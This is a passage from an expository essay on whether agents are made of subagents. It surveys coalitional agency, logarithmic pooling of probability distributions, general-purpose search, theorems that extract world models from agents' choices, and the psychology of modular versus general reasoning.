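I think the efficiency argument holds for parties that have no private information and can't break their contract, and that Ngo is right about most other parties. But his examples fit companies and treaties better than they fit minds. It is unclear how much information one part of a brain could hide from another, or what it would mean for a part to break a deal.

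### Agreeing on a procedure

Ngo's alternative is *coalitional agency*, in which an agent consists of subagents that compete and cooperate, and each subagent consists of smaller ones. Marvin Minsky made a similar proposal in *The Society of Mind* in 1986. The subagents bargain over a procedure for making decisions instead of settling on one utility function, and the procedure can then handle decisions that none of them foresaw. They might vote, for instance, or put a different subagent in charge of each type of decision.

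Ngo wants the procedure to be *incentive-compatible*, meaning that each member does best by following it honestly. His favourite example is the rule that one person cuts the cake and the other chooses. The rule isn't perfectly incentive-compatible, because if Alice is cutting and knows that Bob loves icing, she can cut a small piece with all the icing on it and keep the large plain one. But she can guarantee herself half the cake, by her own reckoning, by cutting two pieces she values equally, even if she doesn't trust Bob.

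A rule for cutting cakes has no beliefs or goals, which is a problem if the coalition is supposed to be an agent. To solve this, Ngo draws on active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats a goal as a belief too rigid to give up. Someone who is rigidly confident that she will be warm puts on a coat when she feels cold, and so makes the belief true. Ngo would divide such an agent into clusters of roughly consistent beliefs and goals. The clusters would make predictions by betting against each other, bid for the right to carry out plans, and vote on what the plans should achieve. The betting odds could then count as the coalition's beliefs, and the results of the votes as its goals.

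Ngo suspects that expected utility maximisers who bargained over procedures would often arrive at something like this. One piece of evidence is Andrew Critch's finding that agents who disagree about the future should bet their influence over the group on their predictions, so that those who turn out to be right end up with more power. But Ngo describes the whole proposal as tentative, and his definition of a subagent leaves the theorist to decide how closely the beliefs and goals in a cluster must fit together. Depending on how close the fit must be, a subagent might be anything from a cluster concerned with a single object to an entire ideology.

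### Wholes of the same kind as their parts

In *Hierarchical Agency*, AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit asks for a theory in which a whole and its parts are the same kind of mathematical object. He gives the example of a theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract. This doesn't meet the requirement, because a contract is not an agent and so can't be a member of a larger group. Harsanyi's theorem meets it, because a weighted sum of utility functions is another utility function.

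Kulveit also wants the theory to represent something like beliefs and goals, and to be rich enough to describe real organisations, such as a company that believes something its employees don't, or that wants them to be more loyal. It should cover cases in which the whole gains agency at its members' expense. He would even like it to express what it means for a person to be kind to her own conflicting desires rather than suppress them. A weighted sum can't express any of this because, apart from its fixed weights, it contains no information about how the members and the group treat each other.

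Kulveit has no firm answer to when a collection of agents becomes an agent. In practice, he asks whether it is useful to predict the collection's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. This works fairly well for a company and badly for a crowd in a shopping centre. It tests a description of the collection, like the friend's committee of Sleep, Dinner and Savings, so we learn little from it about how the collection works inside.

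A reviewer of Kulveit's essay offered a toy model with a more precise test. In it, a decision can be intentional if some beliefs and some utility function would make it the agent's single best choice. Two players each choose heads, tails or a coin toss. If both toss a coin, each player's choice can be intentional. For example, a player may want the two results to match but believe that the other will somehow counter any definite choice of heads or tails. But the pair's joint choice cannot be intentional. All four possible results are equally likely, so the joint choice is worth the average of their utilities, and choosing the best of the four directly would always be at least as good. If each player chooses a definite side, the pair's joint choice can be intentional too.

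So a group of agents can fail to be an agent even though every member acts for a purpose, for the same reason that Alice and Bob's merged agent could not prefer a coin toss. Anyone who agrees with Garrabrant about independence would also reject this test.

### The case for a single agent

If coalitional agency is a claim about all agents, it is false. A critic responding to Ngo's conference remarks pointed out that a simple chess program plays to win but contains no subagents. It searches through possible moves and scores the positions with a fixed formula. The critic also cited a program that approximates AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and plans to maximise its reward. This program has one set of beliefs and one reward signal, and it has learned a variety of games from scratch.

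Another problem is that if every agent consists of smaller agents, the division never ends. Ngo replies that it ends at subagents so limited that the difference between planning and habit hardly matters. For example, a subagent might exist only to pick up a cup within the next second, scoring 1 if it succeeds, 0 if it doesn't, and −10 if it knocks the cup over.

Ngo's more defensible claim is about agents that have to form new concepts in a world too complicated to plan out fully. The chess program Stockfish can safely make moves that break every rule of thumb because it has calculated so far ahead. A person with a clever plan for moving house can't calculate that far, so she needs another part of her to object that plans like this usually go wrong, even if that part can't find the mistake. Ngo thinks that forcing both ways of thinking into one set of concepts would lose something. He accepts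 that a coalition and an ideal planner would come to behave alike if they could plan in the real world as precisely as Stockfish plans in chess.

This is a good argument for having several models of the world, but a weaker one for having several *agents*. A warning that a plan will fail is a prediction, and a part of the mind could produce it without wanting anything. The critic similarly accepts that a mind might need several incompatible models, but sees no advantage in having them compete.

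The critic also expects selection to turn subagents into something more like gears. A Portuguese man o' war is a colony of small organisms with different jobs, but they work together so closely that most people take it for a jellyfish. One of Ngo's readers gave an evolutionary reason to expect this in a body but not in a village, which is that an animal's organs survive or die together, whereas villagers can do well at each other's expense. If so, a theory that treats every level alike will miss something important about the level at which selection acts.

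The critic suggests that a coalition might not last, because its members might pick a leader at random, after which the group would behave as an ordinary maximiser. Ngo answers that this would be very inefficient. In the cake example, whether it is inefficient depends on what the members want. If every cake is worth the same, a random leader who takes all ten gives each of the two members an average of five, the same as sharing equally. If utility is the square root of the number of cakes, a random leader gives each member an average utility of only 1.58, compared with 2.24 from sharing. But a single agent that maximised the sum of the members' utilities would also share the cakes in that case, so the inefficiency of random leaders is not a reason to keep the coalition.

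### Agents as probability distributions

Ngo worked out part of his programme mathematically with Su Hyeong Lee and Risi Kondor in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. The paper represents an agent as a set of probabilities over outcomes. As in active inference, these probabilities reflect both what the agent expects and what it favours, so a hungry agent gives a high probability to outcomes in which it eats. The agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. This suits language models, because they are trained to give a high log-probability to the text they are shown.

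On a log scale, logarithmic pooling becomes a weighted sum. If agents *P*₁ to *Pₙ* have weights *β*₁ to *βₙ* that add up to one, their pool *P* satisfies

log *P*(*o*) = *β*₁ log *P*₁(*o*) + … + *βₙ* log *Pₙ*(*o*) − log *Z*.

The number *Z* is the same for every outcome *o* and makes the probabilities in *P* add up to one. Since log-probabilities are utilities here, this is Harsanyi's weighted sum plus a constant. The pool also gives each member something close to the veto in Wentworth's committee, because it will almost never produce an outcome that one member considers almost impossible.

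The pool is a probability distribution like its members, so it meets Kulveit's demand. Lee, Kondor and Ngo also prove that we can replace any member with a set of parts that pool to it without changing the larger pool. Many neural networks fit this scheme, because their last step adds up contributions to each possible output's score and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding scores has the same effect as multiplying probabilities, so we can treat each contribution as a member of the pool.

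Suppose the traveller takes the later train with probability 0.5, the slow route with probability 0.3 and the 5.40 with probability 0.2. Pooling (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and roughly (0.391, 0.422, 0.188) with equal weights gives this distribution. For the later train, the square root of 0.6 × 0.391 is 0.484. The same calculation gives 0.290 for the slow route and 0.194 for the 5.40. Dividing each result by their total of 0.968 gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

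Other splits also work. We can choose nearly any distribution for the first part, then find the second by squaring the traveller's probabilities, dividing by the first part's probabilities and rescaling. If the first part is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), which favours the cheap 5.40, the second is roughly (0.708, 0.255, 0.038). The traveller behaves identically under both splits, even though only this one gives her a thrifty part. A more general theorem in the paper lets us choose several members in advance, then add others so that the combination still gives the required distribution.

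The definition of an agent is also very broad. A loaded die has a probability for each of its six faces, so it counts as an agent that favours sixes. The traveller may be fairly sure that her train will be late without wanting it to be. The theorems are about probability distributions, so they apply to a mind only if its parts steer towards the outcomes they predict.

### Who gains from pooling

A split could still be more than bookkeeping if every part had something to gain from belonging to the whole. Lee, Kondor and Ngo measure this with the *welfare gap*:

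Δ*ᵢ* = E*_P*[log *Pᵢ*] − E*_Pᵢ*[log *Pᵢ*].

The first term is the average score that agent *i* gives to outcomes drawn from the pool, and the second is the average it gives to outcomes drawn from its own distribution. If the difference is positive, the agent gains by joining. The difference also equals *H*(*Pᵢ*) − *H*(*P*) − KL(*P*‖*Pᵢ*), where *H* is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far *P* is from *Pᵢ* and is never negative. So an agent can gain only if the pool's entropy is lower than its own by more than the KL divergence.

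With two possible outcomes, it is impossible for one agent to gain without another losing. Suppose agent *i* gives outcome A a probability of *xᵢ* and the pool gives it *x*. The gap simplifies to

Δ*ᵢ* = (*x* − *xᵢ*) log(*xᵢ* / (1 − *xᵢ*)).

An agent that favours A therefore gains only if the pool gives A a higher probability than the agent does. But when two agents differ, the pool's probability always lies between theirs. For example, if they give A probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the pool with equal weights gives A about 0.786. The first agent gains 0.075 and the second loses 0.250. If the two agents favour opposite outcomes, both lose.

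Linear pooling, which averages the members' probabilities directly, fails for any number of outcomes. It is equivalent to picking one member at random and letting that member decide. The average of several different distributions is always more spread out than those distributions are on average, so the weighted average of the members' welfare gaps is negative and at least one member must lose. This is a problem for one of Ngo's suggestions, that subagents vote by drawing one ballot at random, because that is linear pooling unless the voters first agree on compromises.

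With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can benefit everyone. Suppose Alice and Bob are choosing between curry, sushi and pizza. Alice's distribution is (0.3999, 0.0001, 0.6) and Bob's is (0.0001, 0.3999, 0.6), so each likes one dish that the other strongly dislikes, and both like pizza best. With equal weights, their pool is about (0.010, 0.010, 0.979). Each has an average log score of about −0.674 alone and about −0.605 in the pool. By the other formula, the gain is 0.674 − 0.115 − 0.490 = 0.069.

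How much agents gain from pooling depends on how strongly they reject each other's favourites. If Alice's distribution is (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) and Bob's is (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), pooling lowers both their scores from about −0.898 to −0.966. Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that for some sets of agents, no choice of weights lets every agent gain. They also prove that splitting a given combined agent into parts that are all near-copies of it never makes every part strictly better off.

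Alice can gain from pooling only because the model has her choose at random in proportion to her preferences. Choosing this way, she scores −0.674 alone, whereas having pizza every time would give her the highest possible log score, log 0.6, or about −0.511. Pooling helps by making her more decisive, but she could have become so by herself. An expected utility maximiser with her log scores would always order pizza and could never gain by joining a pool. The result is therefore much more relevant to agents that choose at random, as language models often do, than to the maximisers in Harsanyi's theorem.

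### When a whole gains and its parts lose

Suppose the traveller plans the trip with a friend who is keener on the later train and whose distribution is (0.781, 0.169, 0.050). Pooling their distributions with equal weights gives about (0.658, 0.237, 0.105). The traveller gains from pooling, though her friend loses. But if the traveller consists of the thrifty part and its counterpart from the second split, neither part scores as well in the pool as it would alone.

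| | Alone | Inside the traveller | After she joins her friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller | −1.030 | – | −0.911 |
| Thrifty part (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | −0.950 | −1.390 | −1.494 |
| Other part (0.708, 0.255, 0.038) | −0.717 | −1.239 | −0.896 |

The other part does worse in the larger group than it would alone, but better than it did when grouped with only the thrifty part. The thrifty part does worse on either comparison, because the 5.40 has become less likely.

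Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove in general that a whole can gain from joining a group while one of its parts loses. They split the whole so that one part gives some outcome almost no chance. The group still produces that outcome fairly often, so the part's loss can be as large as we like. This works even for a group in which every member gains, and it doesn't change anything the group does. Whether everybody benefits from a coalition therefore depends on how finely we divide its members. If we divide the traveller in the first way, into (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.391, 0.422, 0.188), both parts gain from the same trip with the same friend.

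We can't identify a mind's real subagents just by looking for a division that leaves every part better off, because more than one division can meet that condition. If we change Alice's tastes very slightly and adjust Bob's so that the pool stays the same, both still gain. The condition does rule out some divisions, including every division of an agent that gives all outcomes the same probability, since no part could spread its probabilities more evenly than that.

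The paper also applies the framework to language models. It proves that, under certain conditions, strengthening a helpful persona while holding overall behaviour nearly fixed must also strengthen an opposed persona. But these personas are components of a probability distribution, and the theorems don't require them to be "mechanistically identifiable as a specific circuit or persona inside a trained model".

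## Arguments from how general search works

So far we have started with subagents and asked what they could form together. We can also start with the job a general optimiser does and ask what it must contain to do that job.

### Minsky's agents and the regress

Marvin Minsky argued in *The Society of Mind* that a mind consists of many small processes, none of them intelligent alone. He called these processes agents, using the word more loosely than most people do now, since many of his agents do one simple thing that takes no thought. In his best-known example, a child builds a tower of blocks, and an agent called Builder switches on three others. Begin chooses a place for the tower, Add puts on another block, and End decides whether the tower is high enough. Add relies in turn on Find, Get and Put, which rely on still simpler agents for seeing, grasping and moving. Builder and its helpers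 seem from outside to know how to make a tower, although Builder itself only turns other agents on and off.

Builder and its helpers plausibly pass the working test for a subagent. They have a target, they can look for another block if someone takes one away, and a child without them could still eat lunch. Grasp fails because it can only close the hand. Minsky's society therefore contains both subagents and specialised abilities. It also contains rivals, such as Wrecker, whose goal is to knock the tower down. Builder and Wrecker both work under Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep. Minsky suggested that the longer Builder and Wrecker conflict, the weaker Play becomes against its own competitors, so the child may leave the blocks and go to eat.

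The regress objection, which Ngo also had to answer, applies to the claim that *every* optimiser is made of optimisers, which is stronger than Minsky's claim. That stronger claim can't be true of anything finite. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so if every part divided into ten smaller ones, we would be down to single neurons after eleven steps. An older version of the objection is about explanation. If we explain how the traveller reads a map by supposing a little person in her head reads a copy of it, we still have to explain how the little person reads.

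Daniel Dennett replied in the 1970s that the little people are harmless as long as each is stupider than the person it helps to explain. A committee of narrow, ignorant members can do something clever together, and each member can be a committee of still more ignorant ones. The members at the lowest level only answer yes or no, and a simple machine can replace them. Ngo's cup-lifting subagent is near the bottom of such a hierarchy.

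According to Dennett's reply, the lowest parts are not goal-directed. An old-fashioned thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as it warms and opens a switch. The strip has no target temperature, and would bend further in an oven. So at some level, goal-directed things are made of parts without goals. Dennett's reply allows the same to be true of the traveller, whose skills might combine directly into one general planner with no subagents in between. His reply makes Minsky's picture possible, but we need other reasons to believe it.

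### One procedure, many subgoals

John Wentworth has a different account of what does the planning. He uses *general-purpose search* to mean any process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or does well on the goal. This is only one part of general problem-solving, which also involves gathering information and carrying out plans. People and good algorithms don't usually search by inventing whole plans and throwing out the bad ones, which would be far too slow for most problems, though Wentworth thinks many people picture search this way.

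Suppose someone wants to drive from Los Angeles to Seattle. Listing and comparing complete routes would take far too long. A better method is to find routes from Los Angeles to places on the way, such as San Francisco, Sacramento or Portland, and build on those. Finding each of these routes is a smaller problem of the same kind. The procedure is retargetable, meaning that it can work with different destinations, so it can retarget itself by calling itself on the smaller problem.

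The procedure uses a heuristic, or rule of thumb, to decide which smaller problems to work on. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, adds the distance already driven to the straight-line distance remaining and explores the route with the lowest total first. On a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle, the drive to Sacramento is roughly 385 miles, to San Francisco 380 and to Las Vegas 270. The straight-line distances from those cities to Seattle are about 625, 680 and 870 miles. The totals are 1,010, 1,060 and 1,140, so A* continues from Sacramento first, even though Las Vegas is closest to Los Angeles.

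The straight-line distance solves an easier problem, in which the driver can ignore mountains and go wherever she likes. Wentworth points out that heuristics can generally be made this way, by dropping most of the constraints, solving what is left, and then putting the constraints back. A person planning a trip to the supermarket may first look only for a free hour in her calendar, then choose the nearest shop that is open, and then work out how to get the frozen food home. If she is always short of time, starting with the calendar will also help her plan a meeting, a holiday or an evening at the cinema. Such heuristics depend much more on the setting than on the goal. Straight-line distance helps with road trips to almost any destination, but is useless for moderating an online debate.

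If heuristics depend on the setting rather than the goal, a general planner can use one procedure for all the goals that arise in a setting, instead of a separate expert for each kind of goal. A method for making new heuristics can help the planner in unfamiliar settings.

A search like this produces many subgoals. While the procedure is working out how to reach Sacramento, "reach Sacramento" is a target, and if a road is closed the procedure will find another way there. But the subgoal has no mechanism of its own. It is an input to the same procedure that was working on San Francisco a moment ago, and the procedure drops it after finding a better route elsewhere. Disabling the procedure would also stop the pursuit of every other subgoal. A standing subagent for Sacramento, by contrast, would persist between journeys and might push for a detour through Sacramento when the driver was going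 to San Diego.

So we can't count subagents by counting subgoals. The traveller may set herself dozens of subgoals in order to get to Edinburgh, such as finding her railcard and getting to the station by half past five, even if she has only one planner.

Wentworth also expects this arrangement because selection favours compact solutions. If a neural network can do a task with fewer of its parameters, the rest can take almost any value, so more settings of the network do the task and training is more likely to find one. A retargetable procedure is compact in that one procedure can, for example, plan all 9,900 possible journeys between 100 cities, counting each direction separately. Even a system with a single final goal has a use for such a procedure, because search is more efficient when it can call itself on subproblems.

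This is a good argument against a separate planner for every goal. It is a much weaker argument against subagents in general, because something has to supply the first goal. One part of the traveller might give the planner the goal "get to Edinburgh cheaply" and another "get some sleep". These parts would then share a planner that had no goal of its own, and they might compete to use it. Whether they were subagents would depend on whether they could do anything besides supply a goal. The same doubt applied to her hunger when the buffet car was shut.

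### How general is the search?

Rohin Shah doubted that trained systems would rely on search this heavily. In an exchange with Wentworth about a proposal to redirect an AI system's search towards a chosen goal, he said he expected such systems to be much more closely tuned to their training domains and to use search in a more cursory way. He thought the same was true of people.

Wentworth answered with the example of a colleague who helps run the forum LessWrong. Over a couple of years, this man had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, build a prototype of an office, deal with neighbours' complaints during a party, and ship books abroad in time for Christmas. He did most of these tasks only once, and did them decently. It seems unlikely that evolution or practice had given him a separate optimiser for each. Wentworth conceded that most people spend most of their time repeating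 solutions they already have, without using the general process much.

Shah said that when he first objected, he hadn't been thinking about search that calls itself on subproblems. He accepted that this was a plausible design for a trained system, but he still expected more tuning and less search.

The two views may disagree less than they seem to. Wentworth's heuristics are tuned to a setting, and stored solutions are tuned even more narrowly, so a general planner would often look like a collection of specialists. The difference should show when someone has an unfamiliar goal in a familiar setting, or a familiar goal in an unfamiliar setting. If the traveller has only well-tuned routines, she should do badly in both cases. If she has a general search and heuristics suited to railways, she should cope with any new destination in Britain but struggle at first on a sailing boat.

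The compactness argument is also less secure than Wentworth's example suggests. Searching takes time, while a habit can produce an answer at once, so a system that has to act quickly may do better with many bulky habits than with one compact search procedure. The colleague's record shows that he can handle many kinds of task, but not that he uses a single process for all of them. A few broad planners, such as one for people and one for objects, could have produced the same record.

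### From agent-like behaviour to agent-like structure

Scott Garrabrant asked a more general question, whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He roughly described this architecture as a world model, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will lead to the goal. He admitted that the question was not well specified, and that part of the work would be finding definitions that made the answer both true and interesting. For example, it would be cheating to define agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce.

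The obvious counterexample is a giant lookup table, like the one Shah's second player of noughts and crosses uses. A table that lists the right action for every possible series of observations can behave exactly like an agent without containing any search or model. Garrabrant replied that such a table may have to come from somewhere agent-like. To fill it in, someone has to work out the best moves, perhaps with minimax. Even if a program printed every possible table, someone would still have to pick out the good one. He therefore looked for agent-like architecture in the program itself, its causal history, or the process that brought the program to our attention.

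This rescues the principle but makes it much less useful for finding out what is inside something. One commenter raised the example of the *Sphex* wasp, which is known for repeating the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus. If natural selection produced that routine, the search may have happened over millions of years among the wasp's ancestors, and the wasp itself need not do any searching. Garrabrant said he would like his definition to include evolution. Similarly, the agent-like structure behind the traveller's behaviour could be in what Hubinger calls the base optimiser rather than in her head. That seems unlikely for someone who can handle unfamiliar timetables, but the principle alone doesn't rule it out.

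Wentworth (2022) set a stricter standard in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*. He wanted a proof that any system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a world model and a search process. Both must be real modules, meaning that the search takes in problems and returns plans, the world model takes in observations and returns answers to queries, and nothing else except random noise crosses either boundary. A proof does not meet this standard if it shows only that the system behaves *as if* it had these parts, or if it assumes an environment with no hidden state, since the real world contains much that an agent can't see.

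Alex Flint, responding to the essay, described a planner that would arrive at a good plan without ever storing its overall view of the world:

1. Start with any plan.
2. Sample some possible models of the world, and score each by how well it fits the evidence.
3. Adjust the plan slightly to do better in each model, with more weight on the models that fit well.
4. Repeat with fresh samples.

Flint argued that after enough rounds, the plan should be the same as if the system had first worked out what to believe and then planned. Yet the system's memory would contain only a plan and a few temporary samples. He noted that his planner would generally need more computation than one that separates modelling from planning, and that it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient planners must separate them.

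He also suggested things that steer without planning, such as a virus that spreads through a population and leaves everyone coughing. Another commenter replied that the virus isn't robust, because immune systems adapt and people invent vaccines. If the virus evolves in response, the example becomes one of natural selection, and neither of them was sure where the world model would be in natural selection.

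In early 2024, Alex Altair led a small team that tried to formalise the question, and described the attempt in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*. Their working hypothesis was that an agent has three parts: a world model, a planning module, and a representation of its values. They imagine running every possible policy (a rule for choosing actions from observations) in a wide range of environments and discarding those that perform badly. The range has to be wide because a policy can perform well in a narrow one by using a trick. For example, if every environment is a maze without loops, a policy that follows the left-hand wall will always get out.

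Lookup tables would pass this filter, so the team also limits the length of a policy's description. A table needs a row for every possible series of observations, and there are over a trillion of these after 40 yes-or-no observations, while a program that works out its actions can stay short. A ten-line program can't do very much, so the team keeps the limit at least as long as the description of some true agent. The team hopes to show that as the running time grows, the required performance gets closer to the ideal and the length limit shrinks, the remaining policies must have more and more agent structure.

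Altair says this is not yet a conjecture, because most of its terms, including "degree of agent structure", are undefined. Even a complete proof would not show that agents contain subagents. A world model, a planning module and a set of values are mechanistic parts, and none of them has to pursue a goal of its own. The values might be a single utility function or the result of negotiation among several subagents.

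### Extracting a world model from choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that we can recover one of the three parts, an accurate model of the environment, from an agent's choices alone if the agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals.

The environment has finitely many states and at least two possible actions. An agent can get from any state to any other, and taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ with a fixed probability *P*. The agent always knows which state it is in and never chooses at random. It receives goals from outside, each of which is a sequence of steps to achieve in order, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's *depth* is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible, where *δ* is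 its failure rate.

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose the 5.40 train arrives on time with probability 0.7, and we want to work out that probability by watching what the traveller does. We set her a goal that she can achieve in either of two ways. Over ten trips on the train, she can arrive on time *at most six* times or *more than six* times. She has to choose between these options with her first action, say by turning left out of her front door for the first and right for the second.

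She can't make the train punctual, so she should choose whichever option is more likely. The probability of more than six punctual arrivals is 0.65, so she turns right. When we change six to seven, the probability of at most seven punctual arrivals is 0.62, so she turns left. From this switch, we can infer that seven is the median number of punctual arrivals in ten journeys, so the train's probability of being on time must be between about 0.645 and 0.741. Asking about more journeys narrows the range. If we do this for every state, action and outcome, we get the whole world model without examining her thoughts or observing any trains.

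An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, so the estimate is rougher. If *P̂* is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

For *P* = 0.7, a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.068. To make this bound ten times smaller, the agent must handle goals about a hundred times as deep. Even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if it can keep to that rate on deep enough goals. But it may know little about rare events. If *P* is 0.001, the same depth and failure rate allow an error of 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself.

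The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not the probability that it will. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't learn anything about the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the choices are perfect.

They also tried the method on an agent that broke their assumptions, trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth they tested, the agent failed some goals completely, which makes the bound useless for it. The recovered model was still fairly accurate on average, and it improved with the depth of the goals the agent could usually achieve, at about the rate expected from the theorem.

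### Weaker assumptions

Two later papers remove the requirements that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) proves a similar bound for agents that randomise, as long as the failure rate is below a half. Above that, an agent could choose between the two options at random every time, and its choices would reveal nothing.

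He also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. Suppose we ask the traveller to arrive either on time three times running or late once. The probabilities are 0.343 and 0.3, so she chooses to be on time. If we ask for four on-time arrivals instead of three, the probability falls to 0.240, so she chooses to be late. From these two choices, we can infer that the train's probability of being on time is between about 0.682 and 0.724.

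His result for agents with a limited view is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the real states, whether or not the agent can see them. In his proof, a blindfolded traveller can do no better after her first step than wander at random until she happens to have taken the train the required number of times. Cifuentes points out that the only reasoning comes at the first step, that she might achieve a goal without knowing it, and that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. These goals test whether an agent knows the odds, but they barely test its planning.

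*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) avoids part of this oddity by having the agent bet on what it will *observe*, and it requires good performance only on average. A yes-or-no bet on whether the train will be punctual tells us little, because an agent would bet the same way whether it put the probability at 0.6 or 0.9. But if the agent also has to choose between betting on the train and entering lotteries with known odds, we can find its probability from the odds at which it switches to the lottery.

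An agent that is good at only one thing can make do with a very partial model of its environment. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) suppose that we know nothing about an environment with *n* states and *m* actions, and then learn which policy is best for collecting a particular reward. A policy names one action for each state, so there are *mⁿ* of them. Each is best in an equal share of the possible environments, so learning which is best gives us exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information. With 20 states and 5 actions this is about 46 bits, whereas a full description of the environment needs 1,900 probabilities.

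### From a world model to parts

None of these results divides an agent into separate goals. Richens and colleagues say their proof shows that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not how the agent uses it. We extract the model from what the agent would do, so we would get the same model from a traveller who thinks, a lookup table with the best action for every goal and history, or a committee of Sleep, Dinner and Savings, as long as they all made the same choices. The proof also takes the goals from outside, so it assumes that the agent is retargetable and doesn't show where the agent's own goals would come from.

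For the same reason, the theorem doesn't solve Wentworth's problem. It concerns an environment with no hidden state, and it doesn't identify a separate module that holds the model. Cifuentes and Nayebi allow for hidden states, but their results are also about information. Harwood and colleagues assume that the agent sees everything, and they say they make no claim about the form a world model must take.

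Nayebi proves that if an agent faces several separate groups of tests, its memory must have what he calls "informational modularity". If some tests are about trains and others about restaurants, the agent's memory must differ between any two histories that call for opposite, confident bets about trains, and likewise for restaurants. A single memory without separate parts can meet this requirement if it keeps all the necessary distinctions, so there need not be a train part and a restaurant part, let alone one with a goal. Nayebi also proves that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests and remember no more than they need, their memories must match apart from relabelling. A committee and a single planner could therefore pass the same tests with equivalent memories.

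The theorems do require that, if the traveller is competent at enough goals, her subagents together hold an accurate model of the world. Sleep, Dinner and Savings could each keep a copy of the railway timetable or share one. If Wentworth is right that selection favours compact solutions, they probably share one, and perhaps a planner as well. The traveller would then have at least some machinery that serves every goal and has none of its own, which counts against the view that she divides into ever simpler subagents until the parts are too simple to have goals. This conclusion depends on the compactness argument, because a brain with three timetables would satisfy the theorems equally well.

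## Human abilities: one general capacity or many specialised ones

Wentworth's colleague coped with many unfamiliar tasks, but we can't tell from his record whether he used one general planner or a few broad ones. Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether human problem-solving comes from one general capacity or many specialised mechanisms. They can also get evidence that we can't get from arguments about search, by changing the subject of a puzzle while keeping its logic the same, comparing people's scores on very different tests, and finding out what people can no longer do after a brain injury.

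### Modules

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor described a *module* as a mental system that has most of nine features to an interesting degree. It handles only one kind of information, such as speech. It works fast, and people can't choose to switch it off. It gives the rest of the mind a fairly simple output and little access to the steps in between. It depends on particular brain tissue, fails in characteristic ways after an injury, and develops at its own pace in childhood. The last feature, which Fodor thought especially important, is *informational encapsulation*: the module can't use what the person knows from other sources. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines seem to differ in length because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still seem to differ after we measure them, so the process that makes them look unequal can't be using the measurement.

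Fodor thought the mind has specialised modules for perception and language, but relies on something much more general for planning and deciding what to believe. For example, a traveller choosing a train may need to consider a strike she heard about on the radio, her sister's birthday or a pain in her knee, and nobody could list in advance everything that might matter.

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby make the stronger claim that the mind consists largely of mechanisms that evolved to solve particular problems, such as choosing a mate, avoiding poisonous food or dealing with cheats. In *Cognitive Adaptations for Social Exchange* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1992), they oppose the view that the mind consists mostly of a few general-purpose mechanisms, such as "learning" and "intelligence", which would work the same way whether a child was acquiring a language or a gender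 identity. One of their arguments is that different problems have different standards of success. For example, a preference for sweetness helps people choose fruit but doesn't help them choose friends.

This is a good reason to expect several standards of success, but a weaker reason to expect a separate problem-solver for each, since one planner could use a standard for food at lunchtime and another for friends in the evening. To find out whether the problem-solving itself is specialised, we need to look at how people reason.

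### Four cards

The best-known evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. In the version that *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* describes, a person sees four cards showing A, T, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The person has to choose the cards she needs to turn over to check the rule that any card with an A on one side has a 4 on the other.

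The right answer is A and 7, because only a card with an A and some number other than 4 would break the rule. The 4 doesn't matter, since a 4 may have any letter behind it. Only about 10 per cent of people get this right. The common mistake is to choose the 4 instead of the 7, as if the rule also required an A behind every 4. Wason tried explaining, with examples, that people shouldn't read the rule backwards, but *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024) reports that very few of them then got the answer completely right.

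Now suppose the rule is "If you borrow my car, then you have to fill up the tank", and each card is about one person. The cards read "borrowed the car", "did not borrow the car", "filled the tank" and "did not fill the tank". The logic is the same, but it seems obvious that you need to check the person who borrowed the car and the person who didn't fill the tank. In *Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange in a patient with bilateral limbic system damage* (2002), Stone, Cosmides and colleagues report that 65 to 80 per cent of people solve problems of this kind, compared with 5 to 30 per cent for rules that describe a state of the world. Familiarity doesn't explain the gap, because people do badly with familiar descriptive rules and well with unfamiliar social ones.

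Cosmides and Tooby call a rule like the one about the car a *social contract*. It lets someone take a benefit only if they meet a requirement, and a cheat takes the benefit without meeting the requirement. Models of evolution predict that people will keep exchanging favours only if they can spot cheats and stop helping them. Cosmides and Tooby therefore propose that we have a mechanism specifically for detecting cheats.

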